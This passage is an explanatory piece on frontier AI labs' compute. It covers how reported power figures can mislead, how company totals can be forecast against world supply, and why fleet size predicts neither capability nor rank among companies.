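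The fleet is hard to manipulate, but reported figures can more easily be misleading. A company can report either the power its computers draw or the power the whole building draws, which can be up to 1.7 times as much. Companies also have reasons to describe their rivals' capacity selectively, and the estimate for Anthropic starts from one such description.

Company totals can be forecast earlier, because developers must arrange data centres and contracts well in advance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Comparing totals with world supply can also show when growth must slow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent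 in five. Soon after that, their compute could grow no faster than the supply. Estimates of past use come much later. Epoch AI published its figures for December 2025 the following September.

Nobody has shown that a company's total compute predicts capability. Kaplan and colleagues fit a formula by training models of different sizes under the same conditions, but no one can run the same company at different scales. A company that doubles its fleet to serve twice as many customers doesn't have a better model. Research compute should be more closely related to progress, but outsiders know less about it than about any other part of the total. Fleet size is also a poor way to rank companies. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both Anthropic and OpenAI at programming with AI agents.
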